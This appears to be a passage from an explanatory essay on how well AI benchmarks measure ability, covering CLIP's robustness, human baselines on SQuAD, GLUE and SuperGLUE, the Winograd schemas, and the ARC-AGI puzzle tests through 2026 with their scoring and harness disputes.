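A large improvement came the next year. OpenAI's *CLIP* describes a network trained on 400 million pairs of images and text from the web. During training, it had to pick the text that matched each image from 32,768 candidates. To classify a photograph, a user gives it descriptions such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and it picks the one that fits best. It can therefore take the ImageNet test without training on ImageNet.

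CLIP matched the original ResNet-50 on ImageNet, at about 76%. A typical model with that score drops to about 64% on ImageNetV2. CLIP models lost about 6 points rather than 12, for an effective robustness of about 6 points. OpenAI reports that CLIP closed as much as 75% of the gap between ImageNet and harder tests of this kind.

OpenAI also tested the skeptics' explanation of the old gap, which was that models "cheat" by preparing for one benchmark. Its researchers used ImageNet's training examples to fit a simple classifier to CLIP's internal representations. CLIP's ImageNet score rose by almost ten points, but its average on seven other sets of photographs did not improve. This strongly supports the critics' narrow point that training on a benchmark's own examples can raise the score on that benchmark without improving performance elsewhere.

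Their forecasts were less accurate. Within two years, CLIP's results contradicted Barbu and colleagues' suggestion that progress would need new architectures. CLIP did much better on ObjectNet, and OpenAI's researchers found that the design and size of the network made no difference to its robustness. Whether Taori and colleagues' forecast also failed depends on why CLIP worked.

### Whether broader data explains it

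CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways at once, including the amount and variety of its training data and its use of language. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tried to separate the effects of these differences.

Researchers first tested the effect of adding language while keeping the images the same. For 463,622 ImageNet photographs, they recovered the titles, descriptions and tags that people had originally written on Flickr. They trained one network on the photographs with these captions, using OpenAI's CLIP method, and another on the photographs with their usual category labels. The caption-trained network was no more robust than expected from the trend among ordinary ImageNet models.

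Fang and colleagues then trained an ordinary classifier on varied images without a language model. They took 15 million captioned photographs and searched the captions for the names of ImageNet categories to produce the labels. The classifier performed about as well as a network trained with CLIP's method on the same photographs. The researchers conclude that the variety of the images produced nearly all of the robustness. Captions helped indirectly, because they let developers use a huge range of images without paying anyone to label them.

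This is strong evidence, but their caption-trained networks reached at most 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet, so the experiments could have missed a benefit of language that appears only in much better models. A year later, *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still called the cause of CLIP's robustness an open question.

If Fang and colleagues are right, Taori and colleagues were correct that varied data is what helps but underestimated how much it could help. They might reply that learning from captions was itself the new idea, since it made such data practical to obtain. Either way, varied data reduced the shortcut problem much more than many critics had expected.

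A skeptic can also object that CLIP faced less of a change than the older models did. A sketch of a dog is unfamiliar to a network trained only on photographs, but CLIP was trained on images from the web, which includes many sketches. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) removed images from the training data and found that CLIP's performance fell more when the removed images resembled the test images than when they were dissimilar or chosen at random. Familiar images therefore helped, though this comparison alone doesn't show how much of CLIP's robustness they explain. The objection resembles Chollet's complaint that developers can increase a system's skill just by training it on more data. It matters for judging whether CLIP is intelligent, but much less for practical uses such as recognizing a chair with a phone.

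### What broad training did not fix

*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP models were more robust than standard ones to natural changes in the photographs, but generally not on the benchmark's other tests. CLIP also failed at some tasks that people find trivial. OpenAI reported that it was barely better than guessing at counting objects or judging how far away the nearest car was, and that it recognized only 88% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, which much simpler programs had long been able to recognize almost perfectly. Handwritten digits were apparently rare in CLIP's training data, so its poor result on them fits Fang and colleagues' explanation of its success.

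Classifiers also still struggled with unusual angles. *Objaverse* (2022) tested CLIP models on computer-generated pictures of objects, each shown from 12 random angles. The models recognized many objects from at least one angle but did far worse on a randomly chosen one, and the paper describes them as "strongly overfit to standard views". Classifiers' dependence on the background was easier to reduce. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) replaced the background with plain gray, which hurt most networks but helped the best ones, so the strongest classifiers of 2022 no longer relied on the background, at least in that test.

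Current vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in words, can do far more than CLIP, but GPT-6 Astra's results on at-a-glance questions showed that they still trail people on simple visual judgments. More varied data and better training closed much of the gap on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, but it is not yet known whether they will close this one.

The evidence from medicine is less encouraging. CLIP's gains were on everyday photographs, which are available online in enormous variety, while X-rays from many hospitals are much harder to collect. The systems that did badly in the 2026 experiment with swapped X-rays were neglecting the image, so their failure does not show whether systems still use the old shortcut of reading a hospital's token.

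## Comparisons with human scores: GLUE, SuperGLUE and the Winograd schemas

Seven people had recognized about 95% of the objects in ObjectNet, so Barbu and colleagues could attribute the low scores to the classifiers. Announcements that AI had beaten people at language tasks also depended on human scores, many of which came from crowd workers answering quickly for low pay. Critics called these announcements unsound and often added that the systems were far below human ability, but the announcements could be unsound even if the systems were not far below it.

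### How a human baseline is made

Most dataset makers recruit crowd workers, who do small tasks online for a few cents each. The makers decide how much practice and pay the workers get, how many questions they answer and how to combine their answers. These choices varied widely among the best-known language benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Practice with feedback | Hourly pay | Questions answered | Source of the human score | Human score |
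|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | None | $9 | Whole test set | One worker's answer, compared with other workers' answers | 82.3% |
| GLUE | 20 examples per task | About $17 | Up to 500 per task | Majority vote of five workers | 87.1 |
| SuperGLUE (the tasks its makers tested) | Up to 30 examples per task | $23.75 | 100 for most tasks | Majority vote of five workers | 89.8 (average of all tasks) |

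Voting can raise a human score considerably, because independent mistakes tend to cancel out. If each worker is right with probability p, the majority of five is right with probability

p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)².

At p = 0.8, this comes to 94%. In one SuperGLUE task, WiC, the test-taker decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The human score of 80% is an average of individual scores rather than the result of a vote.

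Human baselines also depend on the expertise of the people tested. *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) reports the crowd workers' scores that served as the GLUE baseline. On CoLA, a GLUE task about whether sentences are grammatical, they scored 66.4 on a scale where 0 is uninformed guessing and 100 is perfect. Linguistics PhD students had scored 71.3 in an earlier study. The best system at the time scored 65.4, one point below the crowd workers and about six below the students.

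People also had far fewer examples to learn from. Another GLUE task is to decide whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. The workers agreed with the official answers 80.4% of the time, and BERT agreed 89.3% of the time. Nangia and Bowman had struggled to write short instructions consistent with those answers, whereas BERT had trained on 364,000 labeled pairs. When Nangia and Bowman cut BERT's training set to 500 pairs, its score fell to 75.4%.

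On the GLUE questions where all five workers agreed, the workers' average lead over BERT grew from 6.6 points to 10.2. Unclear questions had probably made the gap look smaller, although selecting questions by human agreement also favors people.

### Thirteen questions

In January 2018, a system from the Chinese company Alibaba gave exactly the right answer to 82.44% of SQuAD's test questions and one from Microsoft to 82.65%, compared with a human score of 82.304%. Many news reports ran headlines like Fortune's *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018). Alibaba's lead over the human score amounted to about 13 of the 9,533 test questions, so a fresh set of questions could easily have put the human score ahead.

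The workers had little reason to do their best. Full Fact's *Are computers getting better than humans at reading?* (2018) explains that the instructions encouraged them to spend 24 seconds on each answer, and that they earned six cents per answer. They could also lose points without misreading anything. When a question asked about the home of the Scottish Parliament, one worker answered "Edinburgh" and two answered "Scottish Parliament building", which lowered the human score. A system's answer could match any of the workers' answers, while the worker representing human performance had one fewer to match.

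SQuAD's human score was meant to check the quality of the dataset, not to show how well people can read, Yoav Goldberg, a language researcher at Bar-Ilan University, told The Verge in an article reproduced on downes.ca. Percy Liang, one of SQuAD's creators, said in the same article that even elementary school reading tests were harder because they include questions about why people did things. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected on the day of the Fortune article that the test showed only that machines could highlight relevant passages, The Next Web reported.

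Pranav Rajpurkar, who also helped create SQuAD, defended it more modestly. He pointed out that before the dataset existed, nobody knew for certain whether computers would ever answer simple questions about Wikipedia as well as people. The systems' scores were real progress on that task, even if the headlines were wrong.

Two years later, Miller, Krauth and colleagues set a better human baseline in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020). They practiced on 500 SQuAD questions, compared their answers with the official ones, and then answered about 1,000 more. They did much better than the crowd workers. The critics were therefore right about the 2018 announcements, because the systems had beaten a human score that practiced readers could easily exceed. By 2020, however, the best models did about as well as practiced readers on SQuAD-style questions.

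### GLUE and its diagnostic set

*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) introduced a benchmark that combined nine language tasks into a single score. The best system at the time scored 70.0, and BERT reached 80.5 later that year. By early July 2019 the top score was 88.4, 1.3 points above the human baseline.

The benchmark's creators had also written 1,100 inference questions, which did not count toward the score, to test particular features of language such as double negation. For example, "I have never seen a hummingbird" entails "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying", but not vice versa. To check for artifacts, Wang and colleagues repeated the hypothesis-only test with fastText, which scored close to chance.

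Six language researchers averaged 0.80 on a sample of GLUE's diagnostic questions, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) reports that models scored only 0.42 on the diagnostic set, at a time when the top systems had passed the human baseline on GLUE as a whole. On some features of language, the models did no better than chance. Crowd workers later scored 0.77 on a version with two possible answers instead of three, so the use of researchers instead of crowd workers does not explain the gap.

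The diagnostic set was not a fair sample of everyday language, and its creators warned against treating it as one. But it showed that a system could outscore people on GLUE and still handle basic logical words badly. It is better evidence for the critics than the SQuAD baseline because people did well on it while the systems did not.

### SuperGLUE lasts 20 months

The same group released SuperGLUE in May 2019. It kept GLUE's two hardest tasks and added six others, including questions about longer passages. Their best BERT-based system averaged 71.5, compared with 89.8 for people, and they expected the gaps to be hard to close.

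They chose the tasks partly because of those gaps. For example, they left out PAWS, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, because BERT scored 91.9% on it and their workers scored only 84%. They also dropped tasks that people found difficult without a lot of training. The large human lead at the start was therefore partly due to how they selected the tasks.

A Microsoft model passed the human baseline on SuperGLUE in January 2021. Within months, *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) described all eight tasks as effectively saturated. The paper argued that a good benchmark must meet four requirements: a better score has to mean a system is better at the task, the official answers have to be reliable, the test has to be large or hard enough to detect real differences, and it should not reward harmful social biases.

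The third requirement becomes harder to meet as systems improve. Going from 98% to 98.1% removes the same share of errors as going from 80% to 81%, but detecting it requires a much larger test.

The requirement that benchmarks have reliable answers directly affects claims of superhuman performance. Bowman and Dahl distinguish careless mistakes from questions on which people reasonably disagree, such as whether "Ed ate a burrito" entails "Ed ate a sandwich". Most speakers of American English would say no, but some regulators have argued that it does. In one study they cite, about 20% of examples from several inference datasets were significantly ambiguous.

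Such questions can make a system look superhuman. Suppose that on every question in a test, 80% of people prefer one answer and 20% prefer another, and the official answer is the majority vote of five people. The official answer will then be the popular one 94% of the time, by the same calculation as before.

| Who takes the invented test | Agreement with the official answers |
|---|---|
| One person | 77% |
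| Majority vote of five new people | 89% |
| A system that always predicts the popular answer | 94% |

The system scores higher than the people because it has learned from the training examples what most people say, while each person reports only their own judgment. It need not understand the sentences any better than they do.

### The 2023 audit

*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined how such comparisons had come about. By then the human baseline ranked 8th on the SuperGLUE leaderboard, 23rd on GLUE and 30th on SQuAD 2.0. The paper compared human and system scores on ten SuperGLUE datasets, including two diagnostic sets. On six of them, at least one of the five leading systems had outscored people.

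Their main objection was that people and systems had often answered different questions. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the systems answered all 3,245 test questions, but people answered only 100. People scored 89.0% and the best system 92.4%. With 100 questions, the standard error of the human score is

√(0.89 × 0.11 / 100) ≈ 3.1 percentage points,

which is nearly as large as the system's lead.

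Some official answers were also wrong. One BoolQ question is whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel. The passage describes shower gel as a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, yet the official answer is yes. In MultiRC, where a question can have several right answers, an item about what changes an object's motion has "Mass of the object" marked as true and "The object's mass" as false, so anyone who answers consistently will get one of them wrong. People scored 81.8 on MultiRC and the best system scored 89.6.

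In other cases, the answer was unclear. Declerck and colleagues asked 25 people at a language technology conference whether "line" has the same meaning in "I tried to make a call, but the line was dead" and "A dedicated line". Fourteen said no and 11 said yes. WiC's official answer is yes.

Mislabeled questions lower everyone's score, but a system trained on thousands of similar questions may learn the dataset's patterns, including its mistakes. The audit gives examples of errors but no error rate, so it is unclear how many points people lost because of them. Low pay may also have lowered the human score on ReCoRD, a test based on news articles. Workers earned only $3.60 an hour, but nobody tested the same workers at a higher rate.

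The audit found no real evidence of superhuman performance. This supports the critics' first claim, although it was usually true that a system had outscored a particular group of crowd workers. The 2019 SuperGLUE paper carefully described GLUE scores as above "the level of non-expert humans". It was unsound to generalize from those crowd workers to people in general, or from these tasks to language as a whole.

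Declerck and colleagues wrote that without a fair comparison, nobody could say that people were still better either.

### The Winograd Schema Challenge

Unlike GLUE and SuperGLUE, the Winograd Schema Challenge began with a prediction about what a machine would need to succeed. The AI researcher Hector Levesque proposed it in 2010 as an alternative to the Turing test. His best-known example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." "It" means the trophy here, but if "large" is changed to "small", "it" means the suitcase.

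The grammar is the same in both sentences, so it cannot show which noun is right. People seem to work it out from their knowledge that something won't fit if it is too big or its container is too small. Levesque and his collaborators, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, thought a program would need similar commonsense knowledge and the ability to reason with it.

They also designed the schemas to block shortcuts. They ruled out a sentence about women who stopped taking pills because "they" were pregnant or carcinogenic, since pills can't be pregnant. They also ruled out one in which a race car passed a school bus because "it" was going "so fast", since "race car" and "fast" often appear together. The test used one sentence from each pair, picked at random, so a rule that ignored the changed word, such as always choosing the nearest noun, would be right only half the time on average.

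Some colleagues doubted that this would be enough. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) quotes a 2011 email in which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that engineers would find clever tricks for this narrow problem without solving language understanding. The same year, the language researcher Eduard Hovy said that a smart graduate student could probably solve it. Vid Kocijan, the paper's lead author, was a graduate student when he built one of the first systems to do much better than chance.

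For years, the test looked as hard as Levesque had hoped. Six programs entered a contest in 2016, and the best got 58% on a preliminary round of simpler pronoun problems. In 2018, BERT did no better on GLUE's version of the schemas than always guessing the most common answer. As late as May 2019, Nangia and Bowman called small, carefully built tests of this kind a serious blind spot for neural networks.

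The scores rose within months. Kocijan's system reached 72.5% on the standard set of 273 sentences in May 2019, and another system got 89.0% on GLUE's version in June. In November, a model called RoBERTa scored 90.1% on the standard set after being fine-tuned on a large collection of similar problems. In most studies, people had scored between 92% and 96%, though one reported 86.5%.

Flaws in the schemas explain only a little of this success. Other researchers found that a system could guess 37 of the 273 answers from word associations. For example, a roof is more likely than a fallen tree to need "repairing". Even if RoBERTa got all 37 right, it must have solved about 89% of the rest. The systems also can't simply have memorized the published schemas, because GLUE's test questions came from an unreleased collection.

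### WinoGrande

The large set RoBERTa trained on was WinoGrande, intended as a harder replacement for the Winograd schemas. Crowd workers wrote about 44,000 problems, and a filtering program removed many that simple classifiers could solve from patterns in the text. People scored 94% on the remaining problems. RoBERTa first scored 79.1%, but by 2021 another fine-tuned model had reached 91.3%.

The filter had weakened the original design by often removing one sentence of a pair and keeping the other. By Kocijan and colleagues' count, 56% of the remaining problems had no partner. Without the partner, a clue elsewhere in the sentence could give away the answer. Some problems were also badly written. In one, a waiter can't cover round tables with square tablecloths, and the solver must decide whether this is because the tables or the tablecloths "were square".

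GPT-3 scored 88.3% on the original schemas and 77.7% on WinoGrande without fine-tuning on either test, so a model did not need to train on thousands of similar problems to score well on the original test.

### What the defeat meant

The systems might have succeeded because they had acquired some common sense, or because working out the pronouns doesn't require any. Kocijan and colleagues favored the second explanation. They wrote that they had been wrong to assume a machine must solve a problem the way people do, and concluded that the schemas were easy to score but not an adequate test of common sense.

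The admission is notable because Davis had written most of the schemas and Morgenstern had helped design the challenge. But if success on a test proves only that the test was too easy, no test can ever count in a system's favor. Their argument is stronger when they rely on independent evidence. Language models of the time still made nonsensical mistakes about everyday situations, and models that chose the right noun often could not pick the right explanation for it. Hofstadter's warning that a high score would not bring general common sense therefore proved correct for the systems of 2019 to 2022.

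That evidence does not rule out that the models used commonsense knowledge on the schemas themselves. A model may use the fact that large things don't fit into small containers to solve a schema but fail to apply it elsewhere. Kocijan and colleagues suggested testing for this with longer tasks and open-ended answers, though these would be harder to score.

### How far behind people the systems were

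The critics' second claim was largely right about the systems of 2018 to 2020. Miller and colleagues wrote new SQuAD-style questions about text from other sources and gave them to more than 100 models. The models' average score for word overlap with the official answers fell by 3.8 points on New York Times articles, 14.0 on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon reviews. The researchers also answered the questions. Their scores fell by at most 3.0 points on any of these sources and were substantially higher than the best model's on each, even though some models had matched practiced readers on Wikipedia text.

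The gap between AI systems and people narrowed quickly on written questions. On the two-answer version of GLUE's diagnostic set, the best BERT-based system scored 0.38 in 2019. By the 2023 audit, Google's PaLM had reached 0.73, compared with 0.77 for people. The critics could also still cite MathQA, a set of math word problems on which people scored 87% and the best system 54.2%. But in 2024, o1 solved most of the problems in the AIME, a much harder math contest.

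By 2025, GPT-4o had outscored crowd workers on HANS, but not people trained in linguistics. The claim that language models are far below ordinary people on short written questions like those in GLUE is therefore out of date. The evidence does not show that the models are better than careful experts, and it does not come from the kind of matched comparison that the 2023 audit recommended.

The claim still holds for some commonsense judgments about pictures and videos. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* includes questions about whether a car will fit into a parking space, much like the question of whether a trophy will fit into a suitcase. In 2026, GPT-6 Astra still scored far below people on that test. Some of its errors may come from misjudging what is in the picture rather than from a lack of common sense.

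## Novel puzzles: the three ARC-AGI tests

Artifacts and contamination raise a system's score when test items resemble its training data. Chollet tried to avoid that resemblance in ARC-AGI, the grid-puzzle test he introduced in 2019 with his definition of intelligence. Every task has its own rule and requires only the basic ideas about objects, number and space that small children have, and official scores come from unpublished tasks. A system that could only recall answers should have kept failing. By November 2026, AI systems had scored above 90% on all three versions.

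### A small puzzle

A task in the first two versions typically has three before-and-after pairs of colored grids and a test grid that the solver must change in the same way. Grids have at most 30 rows and 30 columns, each cell has one of ten colors, and the solver has two attempts to produce the whole answer (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026, *ARC Prize 2025*).

In an invented example, the first pair begins with a grid of four rows and three columns that is black except for a blue cell at the top of the left column. In the partner grid, the blue cell is at the bottom of that column. The rule might be that the cell moves down three rows, goes to the bottom row, or falls until something stops it. In the second pair, a red cell is at the top of the middle column and a gray cell is in the third row of the same column. In the partner grid, the red cell is in the second row and the gray cell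 has not moved. The red cell moved only one row and did not reach the bottom, so it must have fallen until the gray cell stopped it. Gray cells evidently stay where they are.

The test grid has six rows. The right column has a green cell in the first row and a gray cell in the fifth. The left column has a yellow cell in the second row and nothing below it. In the answer, the green cell is in the fourth row and the yellow cell is in the sixth.

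To solve this, a person only has to know that things fall and that solid objects block them. Practice on this task wouldn't help much with the next one, which might be about symmetry or counting. The makers also keep two sets of test tasks hidden. They run commercial models on the "semi-private" set, which carries a small risk of leaks because the tasks pass through the companies' servers. They reserve the "private" set for offline competition entries.

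### ARC-AGI-1, 2019 to 2024

The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private tasks by brute force. The program tried combinations of ready-made operations until one turned the first grid of every example pair into the second. With 100 operations, there are 10,000 possible two-step combinations and 10 billion five-step ones, so the method works only if the rule is short, as many of the rules were. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that all the entries together solved 49% of the private tasks, mostly by variations on this method.

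Language models did much worse. Developers scaled them up by a factor of more than 10,000 between 2020 and early 2024, but the best score by any system was still only about 34%. Scores jumped when researchers began using methods that adapt to each task during the test. The ARChitects, who won the 2024 competition, used test-time training, which fine-tunes a model on a task's demonstration pairs before it answers. OpenAI's o3 preview, which reasoned at length about each task, came shortly afterward.

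| Date | System | Score on hidden tasks | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% | |
| 2020 | Competition winner, brute-force search | 20% | |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% | |
| 2024 | The ARChitects, test-time training | 53.5% | |
| December 2024 | o3 preview | 75.7% | $26 |
| December 2024 | o3 preview, 172 times as much computation | 87.5% | $4,560 |

Two people who had tried the private tasks scored 97% and 98%, and ARC Prize estimated that paying a person would cost about $5 per task. The costs for o3 are estimates based on a later model's prices. Earlier estimates were $200 and $20,000 per task.

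OpenAI had trained the preview on three-quarters of the public training tasks. Those tasks exist to teach the format, so the rules allowed this, but ARC Prize could not tell how much it had helped. Even with the larger budget, the preview failed about 9% of the public test tasks, including some that people find straightforward. The version of o3 that OpenAI released was a different model and scored 53% at its medium setting.

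ARC-AGI-1 is now saturated. ARC Prize's *Results* lists ten model releases tied at 98.5%.

### ARC-AGI-2

The makers had found several faults in the first version. Brute force solved too many tasks. They had also used the same 100 private tasks in four competitions, where entrants received about 10,000 scores on them, so teams could gradually tune their programs to those tasks.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format but combined several rules in each task. In one task, the solver must crop the picture to a framed area, resize the colored shapes, and fit each shape into a matching hole. The makers tested candidate tasks on 407 members of the public and kept only those that at least two people had solved. ARC Prize therefore says people can solve every task, which is true of the group as a whole, but individuals solved 66% of the test grids they attempted.

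AI systems again started near zero on the new version. In December 2024, Chollet had suggested that o3 might score under 30% on it even with a lot of computation. The released o3 scored 3%, and the test's makers treated anything below 5% as noise.

| Date | System | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3, medium setting | 3.0% | |
| November 2025 | NVARC, competition winner | 24.0% | $0.20 |
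| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with added software from the company Poetiq | 54% | about $30 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | |
| December 2026 | Yi-Chia Chen, competition winner | 91.25% | |

Chen's score is lower than GPT-6.2's but is better evidence in two ways. Chen's system ran offline on the private set, so no company could have seen the tasks beforehand. It also had to stay within the competition's computing limit, which ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* gives as $50 for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents each. The best systems are now much cheaper than people on these puzzles. The people who tested ARC-AGI-2 earned $115 to $150 per session and attempted about 26 test grids in each, or roughly $5 per grid before bonuses.

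Few expected teams to pass the competition's 85% target within its limits so soon. After the 2025 competition, ARC Prize (2025) wrote that closing the remaining accuracy gap was mainly an engineering problem, but that closing the efficiency gap would take science and new ideas. A year later, *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported that four teams had passed the target within those limits.

One leading entrant attributes the gains mostly to engineering. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a system that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. The system used an open Chinese language model compressed to fit on four modest graphics processors. Several copies of the model wrote and tested small programs for each puzzle, and another checked their answers. Frieder credits many complementary design and training choices and concludes that no single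 one explains the result.

### Whether models had learned the format

ARC Prize itself raised the strongest doubt about these scores. While testing Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think in late 2025, it sent the model grids of numbers without mentioning ARC or colors. In its reasoning, the model still wrote "Target is Green (3)" and labeled the number 6 as magenta. Both match ARC-AGI's color code, so the model must have trained on a lot of ARC material.

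The model can't have memorized the hidden answers this way, but it could have had extensive practice on similar puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes how a developer could have a model invent new puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the solutions automatically, and then train on the reasoning that worked. Millions of repetitions could cover the likely rules so densely that the model would hardly need to adapt to a new one. The foundation believes something like this happened, whether or not developers intended it, but does not know how much it raised scores.

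The color code is good evidence of exposure to ARC data but weak evidence of inflated scores, since knowing that 6 means magenta does not help a model find a puzzle's rule. The large differences between scores on different ARC tests are stronger evidence of inflation. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, which uses games instead of pairs of grids. As late as November, a smaller model called Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% and 2.6%. If ARC-AGI-2 measured a general ability to handle novelty, models that did well on it should have done better on ARC-AGI-3. However, part of the difference came from how ARC Prize ran the games.

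### ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize launched its third test in March 2026. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but gets no instructions and is not told the goal. The player has to experiment to work out the rules and the goal, then plan how to reach it. To finish a game, the player must complete a series of increasingly difficult levels.

A small in-house studio designed the games. It avoided letters, numbers and cultural symbols, such as green for "go", and rejected levels that random play could beat more than once in 10,000 attempts. To check that two games were different enough, it tried to write one program that could play both. If that program was at most half as long as two separate programs combined, the games were probably too similar. Chollet's formula for intelligence also relies on program length. The hidden games are harder than the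 25 public ones and use mostly different mechanics, so practice on the public games should help less than before.

ARC Prize recruited 486 people to try candidate games. Ten people tried each game, usually for under ten minutes, and the foundation considered a game for the test only if at least two of them finished it. This is a loose standard, since a game that each person had only a 30% chance of finishing would still meet it about 85% of the time. "Humans can solve 100%" therefore means, as it did for ARC-AGI-2, that somebody could finish each game.

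### How the score works

ARC-AGI-3 awards points for solving a level in few actions. If a is the number of actions an AI system takes and h is the human baseline, roughly the median among people who completed the level, the system's score for that level is

S = (h / a)²,

with a cap slightly above 1. A system that takes 20 actions where people took 10 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. ARC Prize ends the attempt once a system has used five times the human number. Thinking does not count as an action.

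Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15. Suppose that a system matches people on the first three levels, needs twice as many actions on the fourth, and never completes the fifth. It scores

(1 + 2 + 3)/15 + (4/15 × 0.25) = 7/15,

or about 47%, although it completed 80% of the levels.

The squaring makes weak systems look weaker, so Claude Opus 4.6's score of 0.5%, the highest at launch, does not mean it was 200 times worse than people at understanding games. The human reference also overstates how well people do, because it leaves out everyone who gave up on a level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's own logs that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI had an interest in a low human figure, but a figure well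 below 100% is unsurprising given how the score is designed.

### The harness dispute

To play a game, a model needs a harness, the software that passes it each new screen, carries out its moves and controls how much of the past it can consult. ARC Prize initially insisted on a bare harness because a cleverly designed one can contain much of the solution. For example, researchers at Duke University built a harness after studying three of the public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score on one of the other games from 0% to 97.1%, but on another the score stayed at 0%. ARC Prize itself published a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

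OpenAI accepted that clever harnesses could mislead, but objected in July 2026 that the official one handicapped its models by deleting their private reasoning after each move. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its earlier moves and some short notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest parts. OpenAI turned on two standard settings in its own software, one that keeps the private reasoning and one, called compaction, that summarizes old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, the model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text.

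Claude Opus 5 held the official ARC-AGI-3 record at 30.2%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with that record, but the comparison is unsound because the official figure comes from the harder hidden games. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on the hidden games with the old harness.

Chollet largely conceded the point about settings. He still ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark, but accepted general features that any customer can use, as long as ARC Prize reported the settings and costs. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons less fair. By September ARC Prize was publishing two scores for leading models. One came from its standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model writes, and the other came from an adapter that uses the model developer's own memory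 features.

| Model | Month of 2026 | Standard harness | Company's own memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The case for the standard harness is that it treats every company alike, and that a generally intelligent system ought to know what to write down. The rise from under 1% to 81.2% shows that better models can cope with it. But the human testers did not forget their plans after every move, so scores with memory features, which contain no information about the games, compare models with people more fairly. The very low scores of early 2026 therefore understated what the models could do, though OpenAI's experiment suggests that memory alone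 would not have brought GPT-5.6 Sol anywhere near 100%.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, used a specially built harness that had existing models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened, and plan with it. Their 99% came from the easier public games, and they reran low-scoring games with a stronger model and kept the better score. The result shows how much a good procedure can get out of a model but, as ARC Prize had warned, not how well the procedure would work on unfamiliar games.

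In the 2026 competition, entrants could design both the harness and the model's training. Tufa Labs won with 72.56% on the private games, but the $700,000 grand prize went unclaimed.

### The gap that closed and the gap that remained

ARC Prize had predicted that AI would keep using more actions than people because it would have to explore more. But with OpenAI's memory features, GPT-6 Astra used an average of 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline. ARC Prize acknowledged the mistake and suggested that although brute-force programs waste moves, a leading model generally plays about as efficiently as a person once it has understood how a game works.

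Astra's notes give some idea of how it did this. It invented a compact shorthand for each game to record where the objects were, how they interacted and what it planned to do next. ARC-AGI-3's rules don't penalize thinking, so a model can reason at great length to save one move. People can do this too, but they get tired, and the testers had a time limit. The result shows that Astra needed less experience of each game than people did, which is what the score was supposed to measure, but not that it learned with less effort.

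Money is one measure of that effort. Astra's 99.9% score cost $18,817 for 55 hidden games, or about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempted game, plus $5 for each one they finished. At market prices, Astra therefore cost about 20 times as much per game as a person. ARC Prize also calculated that the electricity equivalent of a tester's brain activity would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game, but comparing that with Astra's cost is unfair to the model because OpenAI's price covers computers, staff and profit as well as power. Such gaps can close quickly, as results on ARC-AGI-2 show.

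### Whether the record supports Chollet

The history of ARC-AGI-1 fits Chollet's argument that larger language models would still fail at novel tasks unless they adapted during the test. Scores stayed near zero as the models grew, then jumped when o3 reasoned about each task before answering. The foundation reported in March 2026 that the newest language models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 when they answered without reasoning first.

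In December 2024 he also proposed that o3 had succeeded by searching through possible chains of reasoning, using its language training to guide the search. He admitted that he was speculating about how o3 worked, but the process he described resembled the method he had long recommended, in which a neural network guides a search for programs.

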